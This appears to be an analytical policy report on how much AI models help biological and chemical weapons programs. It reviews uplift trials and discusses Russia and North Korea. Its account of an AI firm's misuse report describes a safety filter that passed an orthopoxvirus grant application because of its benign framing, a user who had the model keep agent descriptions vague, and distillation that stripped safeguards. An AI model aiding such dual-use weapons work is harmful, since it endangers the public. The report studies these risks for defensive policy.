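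The main result was that people with AI were about as likely to complete the core sequence of three tasks (four of 77, or 5.2%) as people without it (five of 76, or 6.6%). The assisted group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the assisted group succeeded about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have slightly reduced success or greatly increased it.

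The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the assisted group to finish the core sequence. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. Partial progress is more informative, and the assisted group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

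Still, AI tripled novices' accuracy in on-screen tasks but gave them only a modest, uncertain gain in the lab, even though both studies used models of the same generation. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model, which may be because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

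### Tests with trained biologists

A direct comparison would give beginners and experts the same task and the same model. The closest example is a 2024 OpenAI trial included in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the early evidence. Fifty people with biology doctorates and fifty students planned steps in creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts' larger gain favors the view that AI complements expertise, but neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2026.

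Anthropic tested trained people again for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The 33 participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons expertise. On a written virology task, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card, adds that participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete protocol.

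A second trial in the same card asked for plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. *CB Threat Models* reports that graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out. The model tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. A user who can tell them apart therefore gets more from the model, which is the main argument that AI complements expertise.

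| Trial | Participants | AI used | Type of task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | Did well | Did equally well |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | OpenAI's o1 | Routine laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 succeeded | 1 of 5 succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Leading models of mid-2025 | Core steps of a virology workflow | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded |
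| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Leading models of mid-2025 | Computer-based biology | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Anthropic, planning trials | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude 4 models | Written acquisition plan | Much higher scores | Lower scores, more critical errors |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 trained biologists | Claude models | Written virology task | 0.64 out of 1 | 0.37 out of 1 |

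Who gains more also depends on whether one measures the gain as a ratio or a difference. The novices in the computer-based study more than tripled their accuracy, a gain of about 12 percentage points, while the biologists' score less than doubled but rose by 27 points. The tests and their scales differ, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rightly warns against comparing such estimates directly. The review expects a similar pattern for states, which may receive less relative uplift, but for which even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

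The review also describes a middle group, as Bajema and Zarka's appendix does. According to the review, people with basic university training should benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and check the replies. Experts in a neighboring field can use AI to move into a new one, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured all these groups on one task. The published trials with trained biologists also tested only written work, so how much AI helps them in the lab is unknown.

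AI developers have begun to focus more on experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The company now assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. The review urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to develop new tests with outside groups.

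### Can a model teach tacit knowledge?

Much of the disagreement is over whether beginners fail because they lack information or because they lack practice. A good model can supply the information and tell them what to practice, but they still have to do the practice themselves.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb, and to past efforts to document the steps of virology work. From these cases they identify what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that a model can put it into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and report that all gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users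 in developing biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and chemistry is more forgiving than work with living organisms. Aum Shinrikyo was also determined, and its biological program failed. Accurate guidance from the models is expected given the computer-based tests, but it doesn't show how many people could follow that guidance.

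Peppin and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their review calls the evidence on AI and biological risk nascent and often speculative. None of the early trials that compared AI with the internet clearly found a significant gain, and the same contractor took part in most of them. They also stress that getting information is an early step toward a biological weapon, and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials for the later steps. Several of the researchers work for AI companies, which have an interest in that conclusion, but their criticism of the methods was fair.

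Part of the review is now out of date. Trials by Anthropic and by Zhang and colleagues have since shown that models give a measurable benefit over the internet alone on written and computer-based tasks. The review's doubts about whether models help with laboratory work have held up better.

The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. People traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. More than half of the internet-only group managed it alone, so part of the supposed tacit knowledge barrier was weak even without AI. But hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence. Some of those failures had little to do with manual skill. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials because they analyzed genetic data badly, and newer models are much better at that kind of work. A repeat of the trial with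 2026 models might therefore show a larger gain, even if participants had no more manual skill.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this debate defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that someone could write down. Some of it is held only collectively, by teams that have worked together for years, and is lost when they break up. She accepts that AI may help experts find faults, but they would still have to test each remedy in the laboratory.

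Her account fits the Soviet and American cases well, but those cases predate AI, so they cannot show how much a good model would have shortened the work. A model could plausibly have helped the chemists who traced the Fogbank fault compare their results, but it could not have supplied the samples.

### From closed models to downloadable ones

Nearly all the trials used closed models, but a secretive program is more likely to want a model it can run itself. Public tests of open-weight models with human users are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu, which release models for anyone to download. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which also gave accurate guidance. Dedicated biology and chemistry evaluations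 of the 2026 open-weight models are still hard to find.

The results from mid-2025 probably carry over anyway, since the best open-weight models have overtaken the ones in those trials on Raschka's general index. But a general index can mislead about a particular field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how some developers leave sensitive biological data out of a model's training. A downloadable model could therefore be strong at programming but weaker in biology. The review also reports that outside researchers restored some of the missing ability in one specialized biology model by training it further. A state with the right data and staff could try the same.

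Anthropic's planning trials and the Active Site study both removed safeguards, so in that respect they also match a downloaded model better than an ordinary account. Public users of closed models increasingly face strict safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, which blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A government that signs up for the public version would therefore get less help than the trials measured, while one that runs its own model could get about as much.

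The results with trained biologists are harder to apply to open-weight models, because they come from a more recent model. If open-weight models trail by about three months in biology, as they do on general tests, one that helps as much as Mythos Preview did may already be available for download. No public trial has tested whether any open-weight model helps that much.

### One person at a bench and an organization of hundreds

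A trial measures how individuals perform on average, but an organization can have many people attempt a task and use whoever succeeds. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of mastering a difficult procedure in eight weeks, and AI raises that to 7%, which is roughly what the Active Site trial suggests. If ten people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, without AI, and 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, with it. If a hundred people try, the chance is above 99% either way. Anyone who succeeds can then teach the others, which the trial did not allow. For a large program, AI is therefore likely to save time on any single skill rather than determine whether someone masters it.

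The calculation assumes that people fail for different reasons. If everyone asks the same model and gets the same wrong answer, ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. A state might avoid this by using several models and having experienced staff check the answers, but no trial has tested how errors spread through a team that relies on one model.

An organization also divides the work among different people. Fewer than 7% of Active Site's participants finished the core sequence, partly because each had to learn every step, but more than half mastered at least one step. A program would still have to make the steps fit together, which Hong and colleagues did not test. They also provided the laboratory and materials, so their trial cannot show whether AI would help a group set up a laboratory or run a project from start to finish.

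The trials also tested people working separately, so they did not measure how AI affects teams and could not detect the communication failures that hurt past programs. A model might help a chemist understand an engineer's report, but it might also lead colleagues to stop asking each other questions, and the team would then build up less of the shared knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination between departments to slow the use of AI even in capable states.

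The comparison between beginners and experts also changes over time. The longest trial lasted eight weeks, and its participants were still beginners at the end. A state program runs for years, and its beginners become experienced with or without AI. An early gain from AI could fade as they learn, or grow as they get better at using the models. Active Site's participants rated AI as less helpful in week eight than in week two, but that could equally be because the tasks were harder or because the participants had become more skilled.

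Finally, these trials used general models and did not give participants a weapons program's records. Only a government that holds such records could test how much a model trained on them would add, and that government would have little reason to publish the result.

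## What can AI add to a mature program such as Russia's?

Russia could run such a test itself. It inherited records, buildings and staff from the Soviet biological weapons program, the largest in history, which Moscow secretly continued after joining the BWC. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and according to The Geopost, he signed a decree that April ordering a complete halt. Western governments doubt that everyone complied.

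### What outsiders know and what they infer

In its April compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program. In its view, Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and now has a "highly capable" program that could produce and deploy weapons for a range of military purposes. The public evidence is circumstantial. In 2024 a multimillion-dollar renovation continued at the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet military scientists once worked on viruses as weapons. Russia has never mentioned a defense ministry site in its annual BWC declarations, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.

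All this is suspicious, but a government with a purely defensive program might also renovate its laboratories and hide them. The department presumably bases its finding on secret intelligence, which outsiders can't check. Inspectors can't settle the matter either. Russia, Britain and the United States visited some of each other's sites in the 1990s, but Russia never opened Sergiyev Posad or the 48th Institute's other two centers, in Yekaterinburg and Kirov. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The Geopost that they remained "black boxes". US intelligence has been wrong about such programs before, underestimating the Soviet one and judging in October 2002 that Iraq's was active again.

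The most detailed public description of the organization is *Ужасы нашего городка* (2026) by Dossier Center, an investigative outlet critical of the Kremlin that obtained hundreds of documents. It places the 27th Scientific Center in Moscow at the top, above the biologists of the 48th Institute and the chemists of the 33rd Institute at Shikhany, in the Saratov region. About 700 people worked at the 33rd Institute in 2020. At least 102 researchers work at the 48th Institute's branch in Yekaterinburg, formerly Sverdlovsk, on the site of the 1979 accident. Vladimir Putin signed a new strategy for chemical and biological defense in 2016, and most of these institutes began large renovations around that time. Much of what the 33rd Institute publishes is about protective equipment and conventional weapons, but experts who spoke to the outlet gave the reasonable opinion that the spending was too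 large for defense alone.

Less is known about the Center for Experimental Physiology, a newer site on an island in a reservoir north-west of Moscow. Radio Svoboda reports that it was under construction from 2021 to 2025 and that a military officer runs it. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links it to an institute accused of developing biological weapons. The claim that the island's laboratories do weapons work comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has strong reason to believe the worst because Ukraine is at war with Russia. According to Euromaidan Press, the same agency says that Putin ordered the center's creation to ensure Russia's "defense capability and security".

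The evidence on chemical weapons is firmer because laboratories have tested samples. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England in 2018. In 2020 it found a related substance in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW did not say who was responsible in either case, but the State Department did. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* quotes the department's finding that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program". This is compatible with the OPCW's 2017 announcement that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, once almost 40,000 tons, because the announcement did not cover undeclared weapons.

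The OPCW has confirmed a riot-control agent in samples from the front line in Ukraine, again without naming who used it. The CWC allows police to use such agents but bans them as a method of warfare. US threat assessments excerpted by the Belfer Center judge that Russian forces "almost certainly continue using chemicals", with hundreds of reported attacks since late 2022. In 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services also reported widespread Russian use. 33rd Institute documents obtained by the Dossier Center identify an agent of this type as the filling of a grenade the institute helped develop. These attacks are good evidence that Russia is willing to break the treaty, but weaker evidence of advanced skill, since many police forces have similar grenades.

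Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine and says that Ukraine uses them. Its foreign ministry dismissed an earlier US compliance report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In June 2026 the Russian defense ministry said that captured documents pointed to military research at US-backed laboratories in Ukraine, according to Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026). The UN had said in 2022 that it knew of no biological weapons program there. In September the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for new mechanisms under the BWC to assess scientific advances and check related research, Sputnik's Chinese service reported, but Russia has not offered Sergiyev Posad as the first site to be checked.

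Judging what AI could add doesn't require settling all of this, because Russia has kept specialized institutes, experienced people and decades of records, whatever it now does with them. If the work is entirely defensive, the same analysis describes how quickly Russia could switch to offensive work.

### Why a working program needs little help with the basics

Beginners in the trials gained most from AI when it found the right document for them or kept them from elementary mistakes. An institute with its own files and senior staff can get both kinds of help from them. The historian Milton Leitenberg told the Dossier Center that the Soviet defense ministry had formally accepted 12 biological agents into its arsenal, each after testing it as a weapon. The institute's files contain more about that work than the public literature a model is trained on. A model may well explain a textbook method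 better than a senior officer would, but the officer's department has presumably used the method for decades.

Russia's institutes seem to have other problems, which a chatbot can do little to solve. Western sanctions have pushed the 27th Center's staff towards Chinese, Russian and Israeli equipment. One of its laboratories spent more than 284 million rubles, about $3.8 million, on equipment and supplies in 2022. In Yekaterinburg, residents of the military town protested in 2021 about crumbling walls and burst pipes that nobody had repaired since Soviet times. Robert Petersen of the Danish Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness told the Dossier Center that such problems would not stop the research but could affect its scale and quality. He also wondered how much of the modernization money had gone to corruption.

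The label "mature" also fits some institutes better than others. The 33rd Institute kept its people and buildings after 1991. A neighboring branch of GosNIIOKhT, a nominally civilian chemical institute, stopped paying salaries in the 1990s, and its staff went on hunger strike. Reports of mass layoffs and imminent closure continued until 2019. In January 2026 the branch was recruiting dozens of people, including a chief engineer, accountants, machinists, metal cutters and guards. Most of the vacancies were for work that a language model can't do. That part of the program looks more like a dormant one restarting.

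### Four jobs for a model, and what secrecy does to them

Weapons institutes produce a lot of ordinary paperwork, such as progress reports, purchase requests and statistical summaries. If a model saved each of the 102 known researchers in Yekaterinburg a tenth of the working week, the branch would gain the equivalent of ten researchers without having to find, vet and house them. It might not finish anything sooner, because researchers waiting for an experiment can't use the spare hours to speed it up. But the gain is cheap, because a downloaded model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for most of this work. A better model would therefore add little.

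Secrecy makes even this less convenient than it sounds. While an Italian company was helping to install a machine in Yekaterinburg, its Russian distributor complained that he couldn't call for advice because he was in "a restricted institute with no phone service". Staff there presumably can't use an online chatbot either, so someone would have to bring in a model, install it on isolated computers and maintain it. Russia has plenty of programmers who could do this, but the institute would have to recruit some of them, clear them for secret work and persuade them to live in a military town where the plumbing is unreliable.

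A second possible use of AI is to make up for specialists who retire or emigrate. A scientist who was 30 when the Soviet Union broke up is now about 65, so the last people with experience of the Soviet program are leaving. The 27th Center has already lost almost its entire staff once. In 2006 they left Moscow for Kostroma, where the government had moved the military academy to which many of them belonged, and the center had to recruit nearly from scratch. Four years later, the defense ministry folded the center into the 33rd Institute and sent those who worked on toxic agents to a new institute called Signal. The center became independent again in 2014. According to employees, only its director's efforts kept it going.

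With a good model, the recruits of 2006 could have learned much of the published chemistry and better understood their predecessors' files. But the model could not have supplied what the files left out, and missing information was the difficulty with Fogbank. The loss of staff in 2006 was also less serious than if the specialists had emigrated or died, because they had moved to another Russian city, where the ministry could find them.

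Compartmentalization means telling each employee only what the job requires. A former employee of the GosNIIOKhT branch in Shikhany recalled, "You don't know what the person sitting next to you is working on." A newcomer there can't freely question colleagues, so a model that answers general questions without requiring a reason is more useful than it would be in a university department. But the same rule restricts who may see a retired colleague's notes, so the institute would also have to restrict any model it trained on them.

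Searching old archives looks like the most natural use of AI in a mature program. Records of failed Soviet experiments could save today's staff from repeating them. Purchases for one laboratory at the 27th Center included a digital knowledge base in chemistry and toxicology, which suggests that the institutes want something similar. However, a system that searches all the archives would let its user learn about the whole program, which compartments are supposed to prevent. Security officers could give each department its own index, but the system would then miss connections between departments, which people are least likely to find without help. Or they could give full access to a small, trusted group, at the risk that one defector takes the whole program's history abroad. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed a good deal about Biopreparat without such a tool after he defected to Britain in 1989.

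AI may help most with new research, where even experienced staff don't know the answer. Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected this, and an institute with experts and laboratories can tell which of a model's ideas are workable. There is some evidence that Russia is interested in such research. The Dossier Center reviewed a memo in which a participant in the program argued to the defense ministry's leadership that genetics and synthetic biology were bringing a new class of weapons closer. The US assessments excerpted by the Belfer Center also say that Russian scientists "continue developing new CBW [chemical and biological weapons] capabilities".

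Official memos are a poor guide to what works, though. Some of the ideas, such as weapons that affect only one ethnic group, are still fantasy. A state that already has weapons it trusts may also see little reason to replace them, and each new design needs more testing. Secrecy is a bigger handicap in research than in paperwork. The strongest models run on American companies' computers, so a secret program may have to use a model that is a few months behind, and that lag is most likely to matter in research.

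Secrecy may also keep less AI out of a mature program than it seems to. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 report on misuse that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them otherwise. In a modern program with the same structure, the people who knew its purpose couldn't use a commercial model, but a much larger group of scientists who didn't know would see no reason to avoid one and could ask their questions in good faith.

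### Five cases of state-linked biologists

Anthropic found people who might fit that description among its own users. Its report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Most of the cases had some link to a state. Anthropic believes no other company has published such evidence. The report names no country, institution or individual, and nothing in it connects the cases to Russia. They are useful here because they show what skilled people with laboratories ask a model to do.

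| Research | Setting | Help from Claude | Effect of the safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Military research institute | Editing of later research papers | Blocked the original grant application |
| Avian influenza in mammals | Credible research institution | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the work on weaker models |
| Immune evasion in the smallpox virus's family | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | None |
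| Venom components, with a stated medical aim | State-supported program | A catalogue and a computational design method | Little |
| Redesign of toxins, framed largely as medical | National research program | Research and quarterly progress reports | Little |

The avian influenza case is the most informative about sub-frontier models. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the scientific literature, the design of the study, the data and the order of the experiments. The project was at an early stage, but the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. The company estimates that these models gave "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

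"Clerical" is an odd word for help with designing a study. The company seems to mean that the models organized and polished the work of someone who already knew how to do it, and contributed little that an expert would have lacked. That fits both its tests, in which these models could not perform expert-level biology tasks, and the general expectation for mature programs. But busy scientists don't usually send thousands of messages to a tool that doesn't help them, so the researcher evidently saved time or effort, though nobody outside the project can say how much.

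The case probably understates what a state could get from a private model today. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and the best downloadable models now score higher on general tests than models of its generation, so a weapons institute can probably get better help than Sonnet 4 offered.

The third case gives some idea of what better help looks like. In about an hour, a user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and what to do if things went wrong. The filter let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowledge of how these viruses evade the immune system could also help someone trying to make one more dangerous.

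An application like that normally takes an experienced scientist weeks, and supplying the central hypothesis is substantive scientific work. Still, the comparison with the influenza case is rough, because the two users had different tasks and different models, and a language model is far better suited to a single document than to a long research project. Anthropic reports neither an expert assessment of the application nor a funding decision. A well-written proposal can rest on a bad idea. Even a good one only gets the project to the start of laboratory work, and if the funder meets twice a year, saving weeks of writing may not make that work start any sooner.

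In the first case, the filter stopped an application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The people behind the application appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. The research went ahead anyway, which shows that these researchers have other ways to proceed, and Claude later helped edit the results. If a refusal only means that a skilled group spends a few days doing its own writing, the model would have saved that group only those few days.

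The filter did little to block the two toxin cases, by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons, whereas these users were experts looking for new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. In one case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in quarterly reports to the national program. Secrecy therefore affected how this researcher used AI, but it didn't stop them from revealing the details to an American company by using Claude.

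These five are among the most worrying examples the company found. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and counted roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from sorting documents to actually speeding up research. The count shows that scientists at such institutions routinely use a leading American model, but not how many weapons programs do, and it could be that none of the 35 efforts was part of one.

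### How far the cases can be trusted

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Dustin Volz of The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the military institute's research into a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

Two former officials who read the report before its release were less reserved. Weber, who spent years on these programs in government and is now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the cases were real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of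 building dangerous pathogens. The published evidence shows state-linked scientists, some of whom took steps to hide their work, doing research that weapons developers would also find useful. It doesn't establish that these scientists were "weapons developers" or "bad actors". Monarez's further warning, that such people could use legitimate-looking research as cover, is better supported.

The company also has a stake in the cases it reports. It chose them, holds the only transcripts and judged the uplift itself. The influenza case reflects well on its safeguards, and the company uses the cases to argue for verified access to its strongest biology models, a product it offers. However, the report also describes the hour in which the company's own model wrote the whole application, which a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out.

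A more serious problem is that Anthropic can see only the people who use Claude, and a program's inner circle has the strongest reasons not to use it. If a weapons institute runs a private model on its secret files, no company will ever report on it. The five cases are therefore mostly evidence about the outer circle, where the work is closest to normal science and the help is closest to what any biologist gets.

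### Weapons engineers who already had the hardware

Conventional weapons cases are less ambiguous because their purpose is usually obvious. The same Anthropic report describes two cases in Russia, three in China, and one in Yemen that belongs with younger programs. In the weapons design cases, the users already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it, and they wanted Claude for the software.

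In one Russian case, a small team, probably of freelancers, was building software for a swarm of armed drones. Claude wrote and tested the code, and the team loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The team said it had funding from the defense ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not regard the team as part of the state. The other Russian user described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Claude did most of the clerical purchasing work for him, including finding suppliers, comparing prices and drafting tender documents with roughly 40 items each.

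A user in China, whom the company links to a defense manufacturer, had Claude write a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships from torpedoes. After each draft, the user told the model to play a hostile expert and then revised the text to meet its objections. A weapon can't go on to certification and testing until somebody approves documents like these, so in a large defense bureaucracy the time spent writing them can delay the weapon itself. Another Chinese user collected published information about foreign microwave weapons and compiled a 23-page report for senior leaders, which is ordinary research assistance.

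The remaining Chinese case is the most relevant to secret programs. A researcher with links to military institutes used Claude to build about 16 modules of software for jamming radars and suppressing air defenses, going through 12 versions. The researcher then connected the finished software to a separate model running on an internal network. Anthropic does not explain why the researcher used both models. Claude was probably better at writing the software, while the internal model could use it without revealing the results to outsiders.

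A biological or chemical institute could divide its work in the same way. Much of the software it needs, such as tools for statistics or document search, resembles what hospitals and drug companies use, so the institute could use an outside model to help write it without revealing its purpose. It would then run the software internally, with its own data and a weaker model. This would partly avoid the conflict between secrecy and quality, but it wouldn't help with questions that are themselves secret, which are where a better model would be most useful to a program that has already mastered the basics.

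## What can AI add to a program still building its base, such as North Korea's?

North Korea may not have mastered the basics in biology, but it clearly has in other fields. According to ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, North Korea has successfully tested missiles that could reach anywhere in the United States. It has held six nuclear tests since 2006, and outside estimates put its arsenal at about 50 warheads. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that it had displayed three warhead designs since 2016, in testimony reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026). North Korea is therefore not new to secret weapons work, and "nascent" can describe only part of that work.

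### Which parts are nascent?

North Korea's chemical program is probably past the stage of building its base. The country never joined the CWC, so it has never declared a stockpile and the OPCW has never inspected one. But the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records that in February 2017 North Korean operatives killed leader Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, with the nerve agent VX. The killing is good evidence that North Korea can make or obtain a small amount of an advanced agent, but not that it has a large arsenal.

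Analysts estimate North Korea's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tons, a range that a study published by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, describes as "reportedly" correct. Harris, a former White House nonproliferation official, found the same range in South Korea's defense white paper for 2000 (Harris 2004). The next year's edition used it for chemical and biological weapons combined. Because the range has stayed the same for two decades, even when the weapons it covered changed, it was probably copied from one document to the next. The stockpile may well be large, but nobody outside North Korea seems to have measured it recently.

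The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that North Korea "almost certainly" has a chemical weapons program but only "probably" a biological one, according to The Morung Express' *North Korea in 'strongest strategic position' in decades* (2025). International Crisis Group's *North Korea's Chemical and Biological Weapons Programs* drew much the same distinction in 2009.

The U.S. State Department goes further than the DIA, assessing that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological program and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The published evidence is modest. North Korea joined the BWC in 1987, submitted a blank declaration in 1990 and has submitted nothing since. Its State Academy of Sciences has reported using CRISPR, a common gene-editing method. The country also has biotechnology plants, buys biological equipment and works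 with foreign scientists on dual-use subjects. A poor country trying to improve its medicine and farming would do most of this too, but the department presumably also relies on secret intelligence here, as with Russia.

It also defines a biological warfare program broadly, as any leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for possible use as a weapon. A dozen researchers with official permission would qualify, as would a large factory. The finding could therefore be correct without showing how far the program has got.

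The main independent doubts come from 38 North's *North Korea and Biological Weapons* (2020), in which Harris compared 20 years of official statements. The State Department at first reported a mature offensive program, then for nearly a decade mentioned only research and development infrastructure, before returning to its original accusation. In 2019 it charged North Korea with developing, producing and possibly weaponizing agents, while the director of national intelligence did not mention the subject to Congress. South Korea once said that the North maintained biological weapons facilities and stocks, but later listed only the agents the North could make or might be able to make. Harris concluded that nothing in the official public record pointed to an advanced program. North Korea might never have got beyond research or even planning, or the program might essentially have ended.

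Other specialists have also been cautious. When a former official called the program "advanced, underestimated and highly lethal", 38 North's *Why We Should be Skeptical About Recent Reports* (2019) replied that this might be true but was virtually impossible to know. US officials with access to classified files told reporters in 2017 that they had seen no hard evidence that North Korea had ordered the production of weapons, beyond samples and prototypes. A Belfer Center review found the literature on the program to be of mixed credibility.

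The most recent US assessment, from ODNI, is a little firmer than the ones Harris reviewed. It says North Korea "probably" still has the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and that it continues to pursue some pathogens that cause contagious diseases. The assessment gives no evidence for either statement. But analysts quoted by Asia Times say North Korea probably backed away from mass weaponization because the results were unreliable. If they are right, part of the program is dormant.

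"Nascent" therefore best describes the later stages of the biological program, which are military-scale production, weaponization, and delivery by a purpose-built system. Research, whatever its quality, has gone on for some 60 years, and the program's people are not beginners. NDU Press (2018) notes that North Korea may have applied the technical sophistication of its nuclear program to chemical and biological weapons, but warns against overstating the danger. North Korea seems to have able scientists and an experienced weapons bureaucracy, but it may never have turned a biological agent into a dependable weapon. Other states could be in the same position, and most of what follows applies to them too.

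### What North Korea is known to do with AI

North Korea has its own AI researchers. Hyuk Kim, a nonproliferation specialist who surveyed their published work in 2024, found papers on subjects including wargaming and nuclear reactor safety, some written with scholars in China. In February 2025 a state broadcaster showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University's AI institute apparently learning to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in North Korea.

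The best evidence of North Korea putting AI to practical use comes from crime and espionage. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, Lieutenant General James Adams (2026), director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that North Korean hackers were using AI to automate phishing, write fake résumés and disguise their voices in job interviews. North Korea earns foreign currency through such interviews by placing computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names.

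In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. North Korea used to train people for years before they could do this work, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic found that some of the newer workers could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude. With its help, they passed technical interviews and continued to be paid by their employers.

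This is the clearest known case of AI replacing training for the North Korean state. The job is also close to ideal for a language model, because all the work is text and code on a screen, and an employer who is unhappy with the result asks for a correction. Parts of a microbiologist's job are similar, but the hardest parts for a new program are not.

No public evidence shows North Korea using AI in chemical or biological weapons work. The U.S. State Department says China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, but does not say the same of North Korea. Such use would be hard to detect if North Korean laboratories ran downloaded models, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that they don't use AI.

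North Korea would also have no trouble finding a good model. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have trained models on answers covertly harvested from Claude, and it attributes more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when few of the harvested exchanges concerned those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, so its account deserves some caution. But if the research is right, a weapons institute could get part of Claude's reasoning ability from a Chinese open-weight model, and the model's developer would have no way to ban the institute from using it.

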